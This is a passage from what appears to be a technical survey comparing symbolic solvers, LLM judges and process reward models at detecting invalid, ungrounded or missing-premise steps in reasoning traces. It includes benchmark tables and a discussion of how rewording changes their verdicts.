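Llama 3 approved the following step when it judged whole steps: employees have lunch either in the company or at home; James does not work remotely from home; therefore James has lunch in the company. But James could work on site and go home for lunch, so the step needs a further premise about where people who work on site eat. Llama 3's approval seems to have relied on that unstated premise. A solver cannot prove the conclusion unless some formula connects working from home with eating at home.

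### Negated, removed and invented statements

The FOLIO figures put all kinds of invalid step together. The altered ProofWriter steps separate them. These three examples come from the benchmark:

- Negation: All cold, smart things are not kind. Charlie is cold. Charlie is smart. Therefore Charlie is kind. (The text has the rule without the "not".)
- Removal: If something is blue then it chases the tiger. Therefore the cat chases the tiger. (The premise that the cat is blue is gone.)
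- Invention: If someone is red then they are smart. If something is blue then it chases the tiger. Therefore Harry is smart. (The rule about the tiger has replaced the premise that Harry is red.)

The table shows precision, the share of approved steps that are valid. About half the steps in each set are valid, so a method that approved every step would have a precision of about 0.5.

| Method | Negation | Removal | Invention | Recall |
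|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, fully symbolic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99–1.00 |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LINC with Llama 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Llama 3, whole step | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.87–0.88 |
| DeBERTa, whole step | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.26–0.29 |
| GPT-3.5, whole step | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.49–0.50 |

For the methods with a solver, a removed premise is no harder to detect than a negated one, because the proof fails either way. Llama 3, judging whole steps, caught about 95% of the invalid steps with a negation but only about 76% of those with a missing premise (again calculated from precision and recall). The step about the cat shows why this might happen. Its rule and conclusion fit together, and a reader who has just seen "the cat is blue" may not notice that the step no longer mentions it.

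GPT-3.5 had the opposite weakness. It caught about 97% of the steps with a missing premise and 84% of those with a negation, but it also rejected half of all valid steps. So missing premises are not always the hardest errors for neural judges to catch. Some models overlook a "not", which changes only one word of the sentence.

Wording probably also affects which errors a model catches. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers negated steps in reasoning traces and asked several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, to find them. The negated steps o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139) and came somewhat later in the trace. The researchers suggest that symbols give the judge something definite to compare with earlier steps, whereas with prose the judge must decide what is plausible.

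The drop to about 0.9 for inventions is odd for methods with a solver, since an irrelevant sentence should not help to prove anything. Fully symbolic VANESSA and LINC process sentences very differently, yet they accepted similar numbers of these steps. The figures would fit if around 40 of the 392 steps labelled "invalid" were still valid after the replacement. Sadeddine and Suchanek assume that every replacement makes its step invalid.

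### Invented premises that work

An invented premise is easy to catch when it is irrelevant. But if it makes its step valid, as the rule about caretakers did in Mara's case, only a groundedness check can catch it.

On the same 606 FOLIO steps, 88% are grounded and about 73 are not. The simplest checker looks for each premise word for word in the text and in the earlier conclusions. By calculation, the methods compare as follows (the rates for ungrounded steps are approximate because there are so few of them):

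| Method | Ungrounded steps caught | Grounded steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | nearly all | 12% |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 93% | 2% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 86% | 3% |
| DeBERTa, one sentence at a time | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3, one sentence at a time | 37% | almost none |

These are much better results than those for validity, and a string comparison is among the best methods. There is a simple reason for that. The prompt that produced the traces told the models to use only sentences from the passage or earlier conclusions as premises, and Llama 3 mostly copied them. A trace in free prose would be harder. Even within the benchmark, exact wording rejected 66% of the grounded steps in the ProntoQA traces by Mixtral. (The published groundedness results for Mixtral's FOLIO traces repeat those for ProofWriter with negations almost line for line, presumably by mistake, so they are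 best ignored.)

Llama 3 accepted almost two thirds of the ungrounded steps. When given the entire text and all earlier conclusions at once, instead of one sentence at a time, it caught slightly more ungrounded steps but rejected 12% of the grounded ones.

More recent judges have trouble detecting plausible fabrications. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a test in which language models judged worked solutions containing a plausible but fabricated supporting fact. A judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 29.3% of these solutions, compared with 2.0% of the intact ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart but missed most of the fabrications.

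A real trace can contain several types of error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which presents another checker built on a theorem prover, uses a GPT-3.5 Turbo trace as its main example. Steps 3 and 7 add unsupported information, and step 13 contradicts the premises. A judge of validity, a judge of groundedness and a search for contradictions could all flag this trace, but at different steps.

### One model as judge and as translator

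A fairer test of the solver's contribution would use a current model and change only the model's job. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its benchmark has 900 logic problems, each with between 2 and 19 different proofs, and models must find as many proofs as they can. To grade the answers, a language model translates each step into a formula, and Prover9 tests whether the step follows from the facts and rules it cites. Prover9 then tests whether the final conclusion follows from the cited premises alone.

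Wu and colleagues compared this pipeline with LLM judges by measuring how often each agreed with human experts. The judges, unlike the pipeline, received reference proofs.

| Evaluator | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, with reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash translates, Prover9 decides | 97.6% | 94.9% |
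| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translates, Prover9 decides | 98.8% | 95.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp disagreed with the experts on almost a quarter of the steps when used as a judge, and on about one in eighty when used as a translator.

This is far better than LINC's performance on FOLIO, but only partly because the model is stronger. A program built each problem out of formulas, and a language model then turned them into English. When the pipeline checks a trace, its translator receives examples that pair the original formulas with their English versions, and it has to reuse the exact formulas of earlier steps. Most of the translation problem is therefore solved in advance. The result shows how reliable a solver can be when given good formulas, but not how often it would get them from ordinary text.

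Wu and colleagues give an example of a mistake in each direction. In one trace, the text offers two alternatives, R or M. The text has the rule that R excludes infection, and Step 1 has shown that M does too. Step 2 concludes that there is no infection. This is the same argument by cases that VANESSA used to prove that Mara works late, and Prover9 confirmed it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as a judge, rejected the step, which Wu and colleagues put down to the amount of logic packed into one sentence. (That is the account in the main text. The caption to the example has the judge accepting the step.)

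The other trace, by the open model QwQ-32B, infers "controlled" directly from "operational" and "dispensers". The text has a rule that links the three, but the step does not cite it. Prover9 rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias.

The judges were wrong if a valid step must follow from the premises it cites. If it only has to follow from the whole text, as in the first definition by Ling and colleagues, the step is valid and Prover9's verdict is a false alarm. Some of the disagreement between judges and experts in *LogicGraph* may therefore be about citation rules rather than logic.

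This matters because such gaps are common. Wu and colleagues classified the errors of the models they tested and found that invalid deductions and insufficient premises were especially frequent, while misreadings of the text were comparatively rare.

Solvers and language models disagree in the same way in other fields. On legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that Z3 labelled many more cases "neutral" than language models did. The confusion was mostly between "neutral" and "entailment", and rarely between "entailment" and "contradiction". In *When the Chain Breaks*, any small leap or unstated assumption makes a step fail the Z3 check, a deliberate choice meant to let users inspect a wider range of possible errors. This strictness makes the solver good at finding missing premises but also causes many of its false alarms.

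### How to ask a judge about gaps

A solver tests for missing premises even if nobody has thought of them, but an LLM judge's result depends heavily on the question it is asked. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using traces about moral questions. Each trace describes an image and a short scenario and ends in a judgment. They took traces that two people had checked and made one change to each, deleting a sentence that the judgment relied on, reversing a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one, or inserting a detail that neither the image nor the text supported.

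A judge received three different prompts. The figures are the percentages of traces it flagged correctly, except in the last column, which lists false alarms.

| Prompt | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31 | 75 | 82 | 20 |
| Defines the three types of error | 79 | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Also tells the judge to look for a missing premise | 90 | 82 | 80 | 50 |

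Defining the error types raised the detection of omissions by 48 points without adding any false alarms. The judge could evidently detect most of the gaps but did not classify them as errors until it was given the definitions. This fits the *LogicGraph* example, in which the judges' standard for a complete step was looser than the solver's.

The most pointed prompt found another 11% of the omissions, but it also flagged half of the sound traces and made the judge worse at the other two types of error. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 59 to 40 points for omissions and from 78 to 32 for contradictions. A judge prompted to look for gaps will flag sound arguments too, because nearly every argument in ordinary language leaves something unstated.

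With a single prompt, omissions were also the hardest errors to catch for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. Repeating the check did not help much. When Park and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 traces per error type, it caught every contradiction in all five runs but missed 58% of the omissions every time.

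People, like the judges, miss omissions more often than other errors. In a study of 800 participants who each read one trace, 39% of those whose trace had an omission reported an error, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. About 16% of those who read a sound trace also reported an error. Human review is therefore not an obvious remedy for what the judges miss. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have found the missing sentence too obvious to need stating, in which case it was reasonable to report no error.

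The same caution applies to the strongest figures on omissions. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. The 26-billion-parameter judge that flagged 29.3% of the fabricated facts flagged only 4.7% of the deletions. But the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader could often work out the deleted step from the rest, so the researchers call passing such a solution defensible. These judges are unsuitable for checking that working is complete, but the missed deletions matter less to someone who only cares whether the conclusion holds.

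Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried harder to fix the problem, using notes that AI systems write about medical consultations. They gave each judge a correct note and a copy with one error, and measured how often the faulty copy got the lower score (0.5 is chance). Eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration and 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. The notes are summaries, not reasoning, but the contrast is similar. Rewording the prompt, tuning it automatically and voting only made the judges more or less strict.

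The judge did better when it first listed the facts that came up in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. With this procedure in a single prompt, it caught 36.9% of the omissions, with 6.2% false alarms. The detection rate is still low, but the approach makes sense because an omission leaves no text for the judge to flag, and the list gives it specific facts to check.

For reasoning traces, the equivalent would be for the judge to list the premises a step needs before reading the ones it cites. Natural Program and PARC already list the premises that a step uses or that a model links to it, but these can differ from the premises the step requires.

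### Missing actions and wrong values

If judges miss omissions because there is nothing to see, they should be good at finding errors that are on the page. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health record. The judges assessed the agents' actions, not steps of reasoning, so the results apply only loosely to chain-of-thought reasoning.

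Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models judged every run separately. Her measure, paired discrimination, compares each faulty run with its correct original:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here b₁₀ is the number of pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run, b₀₁ is the number where it flags only the correct one, and n is the total number of pairs. The result equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, as in the last column of the FOLIO table above.

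When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, Δ was about zero for faults that left the answer unchanged, even though the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the complete run, including the data that the health record returned, Δ rose to 0.75 overall. It was then 0.22 higher on average for wrong values than for missing actions, although Ghafouri had predicted the opposite.

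The hardest faults to detect, however, were values that the agent misreported (Δ of 0.45), even though the judges were given both the reported value and the correct one in the record. In a review of 40 verdicts that had passed a run, nine had explanations that included this contradiction but still called the run safe. Some misses therefore depend on what the judge counts as an error, as with the omissions in Park and colleagues' traces. Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning lowered the detection of misreported values by 0.18.

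Ghafouri also ran a program with fixed rules on the same faults. These are the percentages that each method caught:

| Fault | Rule-based checker | LLM judges, average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 98 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 93 |
| Wrong unit | 30 | 99 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0 | 95 |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 100 | 95 |
| Order reported but never placed | 100 | 80 |
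| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 100 | 78 |
| Misreported value | 70 | 49 |

The judges' 95% detection rate on skipped tests overstates their accuracy. Δ for missing actions was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the corresponding correct runs.

The program caught every fault for which it had a suitable rule and almost none of the others. It caught no wrong codes, which the judges nearly always noticed. The program caught 71% of faults and a majority of the judges caught 87%, while 97% were caught by at least one of the two. Combining six judges with one another helped much less, because they tended to miss the same faults.

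The program could not raise a false alarm in the test that produced the 97%, because Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it had passed the program's checks. VANESSA's figures on FOLIO show how badly strict rules can perform when the text does not suit them. A combined method that rejects anything either part rejects also has the false alarms of both.

### Error types and methods compared

The table below gives detection rates for the five types of error from the first section. "Measured" means that the rate comes from Sadeddine and Suchanek's figures, directly or by calculation. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from how the method works or from experiments that did not isolate the error type. The neural judges are Llama 3 8B, DeBERTa and GPT-3.5, except in the row on invented premises, which omits GPT-3.5. Judging by Park and colleagues' results, a current model with a good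 prompt should do better.

The rows come from different parts of the benchmark. Contradictions and missing premises are errors inserted into ProofWriter, whose simple sentences suit VANESSA and LINC. Invalid inferences and invented premises are errors that a larger Llama 3 model made on FOLIO, and the invalid inferences include steps that lack a premise. Entries are therefore safer to compare within a row than within a column.

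Two systems from earlier sections, SymDiag and VeriCoT, are missing here. SymDiag's F1 of 70.7 is for whole traces and cannot be broken down by error type. VeriCoT labels both missing and invented premises "ungrounded".

| Error type | Rules alone (VANESSA, fully symbolic) | Rules with an entailment model (VANESSA) | Translation and solver (LINC) | Neural judge of the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
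| Invalid inference | 99%, measured | 70–82%, measured | 85%, measured | 38–63%, measured |
| Contradiction within a step | about 100%, measured | 99%, measured | 99%, measured | 84–96%, measured |
| Missing premise | 99%, measured | 99%, measured | 98%, measured | 76–97%, measured |
| Invented premise that makes the step valid | Nearly all if a separate check requires exact wording, measured | About 85–95% with a separate check, measured | Missed unless a separate check compares premises with the text, inferred | About 35–85% with a separate check, measured |
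| Calculation error | Rejects right and wrong sums alike, inferred | Depends on the entailment model's arithmetic, inferred | Caught if the solver can calculate, as Z3 can, and the translation keeps the numbers, inferred | Mostly caught in simple problems, inferred from ProcessBench |
| False alarms on valid FOLIO steps | 74%, measured | 36–44%, measured | 45%, measured | 11–38%, measured |

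## How rephrasing changes the verdict

The detection rates above come from steps that each have only one wording. A model can write the same step in many ways, so a reliable checker's verdict must depend on the step's logic and not on its wording.

| Version | Text | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All caretakers have a key. Mara is a caretaker. Therefore Mara has a key. | Yes |
| Reworded | Caretakers all hold keys. Mara, being a caretaker, holds one too. | Yes |
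| Edited | Only caretakers have a key. Mara is a caretaker. Therefore Mara has a key. | No |

The reworded version expresses the same logic in different sentences. The edited version changes only one word of the original, but that change allows for caretakers without keys, so the conclusion no longer follows. A checker that relied on textual similarity to the original would wrongly reject the reworded version and accept the edited one.

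Tests should measure both stability under rephrasing and sensitivity to edits that make a step unsound, because either is easy to achieve alone. A program that approves every step is perfectly stable, but it also approves the unsound ones. *SIFT* (2026) measures both properties for a different kind of detector, which judges whether a trace reflects how the model really reached its answer. Of the six detectors it compares, only the one it introduces had both high stability and high sensitivity.

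A test of whether rewording changes a checker's verdict also needs rewordings that keep the meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 reasoning traces per field with their paraphrases. The model judged 98% of the pairs equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic, where the paraphrases sometimes lost a nuance. A checker may be right to change its verdict on the remaining pairs.

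### When the words have to match

The fully symbolic version of VANESSA matches only identical wording, so rephrasing affects its verdict only when the wording varies within a step. Replacing "has a key" with "holds a key" throughout a valid step leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing it only in the conclusion causes VANESSA to reject the step.

Sadeddine and Suchanek's results indicate roughly how often that happens. This table lists the datasets roughly from the most uniform wording to the most varied.

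| Dataset | VANESSA, fully symbolic: recall | VANESSA with Llama 3: recall | LINC: translations that fail to run | LINC: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0–5% | 0.82–0.84 |
| ProntoQA | 0.57–0.64 | 0.74–0.92 | 3–9% | 0.85–0.97 |
| FOLIO | 0.16–0.26 | 0.60–0.69 | 24–30% | 0.48–0.55 |
| EntailmentBank | 0.04 | 0.69–0.75 | 45–46% | 0.26–0.27 |

Sadeddine and Suchanek did not test rewording by itself, because the datasets also differ in difficulty. A controlled test would reword each step and change nothing else. ProofWriter's steps rely mainly on modus ponens, while FOLIO has a wide range of argument patterns. Many steps in EntailmentBank depend on what words mean. In one, the conclusion is that the Milky Way is made of stars, and the premises are that it is a kind of galaxy and that a galaxy is made of stars. A reader accepts this at once, but "is a kind of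 galaxy" and "is a galaxy" are different strings.

VANESSA's two modes use the same steps, sentence splitting and solver, and differ only in how they match atoms. On EntailmentBank, having Llama 3 match the atoms raises recall from 0.04 to about 0.7. On ProofWriter, where the wording varies little, it lowers recall slightly. This suggests that most of the valid EntailmentBank steps that fully symbolic VANESSA misses fail because of their wording, not because the arguments are too hard for its eight rules. Some of the gain may be undeserved, though, because a mistaken entailment between atoms can also get a valid step approved.

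Varied wording does not explain every case in which a method fails to run. VANESSA with DeBERTa ended in an error on 76–85% of ProntoQA steps but only 5–12% of FOLIO steps, even though FOLIO's sentences are more natural.

### Translations that break and translations that drift

When a reasoning step is reworded, its translation may fail to compile, which leaves the solver or proof assistant with nothing to check. This failure is easy to see and mostly causes false alarms. The translation may also compile but have a different meaning, so that the verdict applies to another claim. Because the output doesn't show this error, the checker can flag a sound step or accept an unsound one without any sign that the translation was wrong.

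Three controlled studies measured how language models translate reworded mathematics for proof assistants. They used textbook and competition problems, not steps from reasoning traces, so they test the translator that a step checker would depend on.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn formal statements into English. Both models then translated the original English statements and the new ones into Lean or Isabelle. These are the percentages that compiled on the first attempt:

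| Translator and target language | Original English | English by GPT-4o-mini | English by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean | 37.5 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3 | 20.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7 | 12.7 | 8.2 |

Rewording helped in five of the eight comparisons. One likely reason is that the new English came from the formal statement rather than the original sentence, so it may mention details that Lean needs and a textbook leaves out, such as what kind of number each variable is.

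The study shows little about meaning because Moore and Shah measure it with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words a formula shares with the reference. Reversing an arrow changes a formula's meaning but leaves almost all of those runs intact. Moore and Shah also checked the paraphrases only with a similarity score, mostly between 62% and 78%, so some may not have been equivalent to the originals.

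Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 60 fixed rules that each change one feature of the English and leave the formulas alone. One rule replaces "if" with "whenever", and another replaces "abelian group" with "commutative group". They applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 olympiad problems. Four OpenAI models translated these into Lean before and after the change. When they sent a model the same request again, they always got the same output, so any difference between two outputs came from the wording.

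The rules changed which translations compiled but hardly changed how many, so the overall compile rate alone would show almost none of the effect. With o4-mini, 40 of 324 undergraduate statements compiled in their original wording and 39 after rewording (calculated from the published percentages). Only 22 compiled in both versions, so 18 stopped compiling and 17 started. GPT-5.4 was more consistent. It translated 35 of the original statements into working Lean, and 29 of those still compiled after rewording.

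The study's headline result is harder to trust. Feng and colleagues report that the two translations were equivalent in 19–56% of pairs, depending on the model. But they count translations as equivalent only if both compile, and both compiled in only 7–21% of pairs. They conclude that rewording mostly breaks the code and seldom changes the meaning. As evidence, they report that of 401 pairs in which both versions compiled, 266 had identical structures and most of the rest had very similar ones. However, this sample contains more pairs from the undergraduate theorems than their compile counts allow.

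Their two main examples show the two kinds of failure. In the first, the model o1 correctly translated "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", using the library's name `IsSimpleGroup`. When the sentence was reworded as "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", it wrote `SimpleGroup`, which does not exist, and Lean rejected the code. Invented names like this caused 34–50% of the failures on the undergraduate theorems. On the olympiad problems, faulty syntax was more common.

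The second example is about the numbers from 0 to n − 1 with arithmetic modulo n. The theorem is that, for n > 1, they do not form a group under multiplication, which is true because 0 has no inverse. When "Prove that" became "We show that", o3's translation changed from the first of these claims to the second:

- `¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))`: there is no way at all to make these n elements into a group.
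- `∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1`: some element has no inverse under multiplication.

Feng and colleagues count this as a failure because the first version matches the benchmark's reference and the second is weaker. But the first version is false, because the n elements do form a group under addition, and Lean's `Group` accepts any operation that satisfies the group laws, including addition under another name. The second version is true and is what the English sentence means, so the rewording corrected the translation.

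Their equivalence test also misses some pairs of statements that mean the same thing, because the program it uses to prove each statement from the other can fail. For example, o4-mini expressed "there is an infinite number" of solutions as an infinite set, and "there exists an infinite number" as a list of solutions without repetitions, one for each natural number. The two are equivalent, but the program did not find a proof.

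### Rewording and editing the same proofs

Gui and colleagues, whose edits to single numbers and symbols are described earlier, also tested rewording. They took 744 theorems with proofs from two benchmarks, miniF2F and MATH-500, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model each restate them twice, once freely and once as numbered steps. A manual check of 100 restatements found no change in meaning. Seven models then translated every version into Lean. A translation counted as correct only if Lean accepted it and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that both the theorem and the proof matched the English. A failure could therefore mean either that Lean rejected the code or that the translation changed the meaning.

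Rephrasing the 244 miniF2F problems raised some scores and lowered others. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% correct (3 problems) on the original wording to 12.7% (31 problems) on one of the restatements. ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs, fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on two of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but lower on all four restatements. On MATH-500, rephrasing slightly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

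Each model translated each version only once in the main experiment, so some of this variation may be due to chance. When Gui and colleagues sampled eight translations per version, the wording still had a consistent but small effect.

The same models did worse on the second demand, that the translation should change when the logic does. Gui and colleagues calculated how often a model's translation kept an edit, excluding translations that showed neither the edit nor the original. The five models not built for this task kept an average of 6.3% of edits to numbers and symbols in a proof. ProofFlow, a pipeline that translates proofs lemma by lemma, kept 26.1%, and ProofBridge kept 41.8%. In one proof, an edit changed 2² to 5² in the instruction to rewrite 4 as 2², but ProofBridge's Lean code still had 4 = 2².

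Edits to the theorem are more relevant to step checking, because pipelines such as *Safe* turn each step into a small theorem. ProofBridge kept about 80% of these edits on miniF2F. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73–86% of cases, even though the changed number or symbol was in the claim it had to translate. These benchmarks are public, so Gemini may have memorized some of the problems. It could not have memorized a new trace, but it could still infer the correct version of a faulty step.

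### New nouns, same logic

LINC did well in a different test. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) used two versions of 81 FOLIO problems. The second version keeps the logic but replaces the main nouns with implausible ones, so "every caretaker has a key" might become "every cloud has a key". The models had to answer the questions, not check steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change.

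| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85 → 44 | 88 → 62 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 → 48 | 93 → 73 | 60 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 65 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 69 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 → 81 | 89 → 90 | 70 → 74 |

LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points with every model, while direct answering lost between 11 and 41 points. But chain of thought was more accurate than LINC with all five models, even with the implausible nouns, and it was about as stable as LINC with three of them.

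The test also suits a solver unusually well, because each new noun replaces the old one throughout the problem. A correct translation therefore differs only in the names of its symbols, which do not affect Prover9's result. Likewise, replacing "has a key" with "holds a key" everywhere does not affect fully symbolic VANESSA. A text that uses two expressions for one thing is harder for a translator.

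### Why a repeatable solver is not enough

A solver such as Prover9 or Z3 returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same formulas and has enough time to finish. In a pipeline, however, the formulas depend on the translator, and the translator's output depends on the wording. Take the original step about Mara's key:

- ∀x (caretaker(x) → hasKey(x))
- caretaker(mara)
- Therefore hasKey(mara)

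Suppose the second sentence instead reads "Mara works as a caretaker", and the model translates it as worksAsCaretaker(mara). No formula connects this symbol with "caretaker", so the solver finds a counterexample and the step fails. Both verdicts are correct for the formulas the solver received. Bansal and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in LINC's translations. For example, a model may use the symbol "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another, and Prover9 cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog without a formula linking the two.

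Like other false alarms, these breaks accumulate over a trace. If rewording a sentence has a 3% chance of breaking such a link, and each break makes a valid step fail, a sound ten-step trace with three sentences per step still passes only about 40% of the time after every sentence is reworded.

A translator that gives the same output for the same input can still fail when the input is rephrased. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the OpenAI models gave identical outputs to identical requests, but changing "if" to "implies" was enough to break a translation. LINC's vote over ten translations removes some random variation, but if a phrase causes mistranslations in most attempts, the vote will repeat the mistake.

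Repairing the code can make the results less accurate. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues returned Prover9's error messages to the model and let it try again up to three times. More translations ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning, which doesn't trigger an error message.

A more promising approach is to translate several wordings of the same step and withhold the verdict if the results differ. SymDiag's second encoding, which restates each step before translating it, is a limited version of this. It can catch mistakes that depend on a particular wording, but not those the model makes with every wording.

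### Step scorers

Process reward models read the text directly, so rewording cannot cause a failed translation, but it can still change their scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models by changing ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways, four that kept the meaning and four that changed it. GPT-4o made the changes and checked them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change in a solution's score.

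| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Assumption invented | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the scores from both scorers by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. A change that small could still reverse a verdict near the cut-off, for instance if a score fell from 0.53 to 0.48, but most verdicts should stay the same.

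The scores may be slightly less stable under rewording than reported. Tiwari and colleagues inspected a pair by hand only if its score had changed by more than 0.5, and they dropped pairs in which they found some other problem. Any reworded pairs they dropped were therefore ones with large score changes.

The scorers' reactions to changed logic were much less consistent. Qwen's scorer usually penalized an invented assumption heavily, but it left the score nearly unchanged for many solutions. Skywork's scorer reacted weakly on average. The published example inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" before the original calculation. If the calculation never uses the assumption, ignoring it is a milder mistake than accepting a made-up rule that the conclusion needs.

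The published results for swapped questions conflict. In the table's averages, Qwen's scorer reacted more strongly than Skywork's. Tiwari and colleagues' main text describes the opposite, with Skywork's scores typically falling by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changing. It is therefore unclear which scorer is better at detecting when a solution belongs to another problem.

The average change in score also depends on the starting scores. ProcessBench includes many faulty solutions, and a solution that already scores 0.1 can lose at most 0.1. A small average drop can therefore mean either that a scorer missed the new errors or that it had already given many of the solutions low scores.

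Not every scorer is as stable as these two. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of solutions but kept their final answers. Math-Shepherd, the early scorer trained on labels from sampled continuations, reacted most to changes of position, which inflated its scores in about a third of cases. This is a looser test than rephrasing, because a change that keeps the final answer may still make a step invalid.

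Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, looked more closely at the role of the question. A small Llama 3.2 model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a process reward model picked the best one. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| What the scorer saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No scorer (one solution) | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 33.0% |
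| Solution only | 31.1% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 23.2% |

The scorer kept about three quarters of its benefit when the question was removed, but did slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong question. In a separate test with another scorer, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models reward consistency instead of understanding the problem. Another, more charitable explanation is that a solution usually repeats the important numbers from its question, so even a careful human could often grade it without seeing the question. But nobody can tell whether a premise came from the question without seeing it, so a scorer that gives nearly the same ratings without the question cannot be giving much weight to groundedness.

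### LLM judges

No controlled test appears to have compared LLM judges' verdicts on the validity of single steps before and after rewording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) comes closest, with a test in which judges had to find the step where something went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. As a control, it separately rewrote the reasoning at the step before.

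| Judge | Original | Faulty step reworded | Previous step reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, so the judges do not seem to depend much on how the error is worded. However, individual results can change in both directions while the total stays the same, as happened with o4-mini's translations into Lean. The test also does not show whether rewording a sound step can cause a false alarm, because every record contained an error and the judges had to choose one of its steps.

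The link between mathematical symbols and detection in *C2-Faith* is indirect evidence that wording matters more for some errors than for others. Words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were also unusually common in the faulty steps that o4-mini accepted, and its explanations for accepting them tended to use phrases like "directly follows" without actually checking the step. But the steps also differed in content, and writing each faulty step both in prose and in symbols would separate the effect of content from that of wording.

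Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how often 25 judges agreed with themselves when their instructions were reworded and when the same instructions were repeated. Rewording lowered agreement in almost every case, and for most judges the loss was largest when they rated coherence. Park and colleagues had changed what they asked the judge to look for, whereas *JudgeSense* changed only the wording of the request. A judge's benchmark score therefore applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model, and separating the effect of wording from ordinary randomness requires comparing results from reworded prompts with repeated runs of the original.

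## What a reader can check in each verdict

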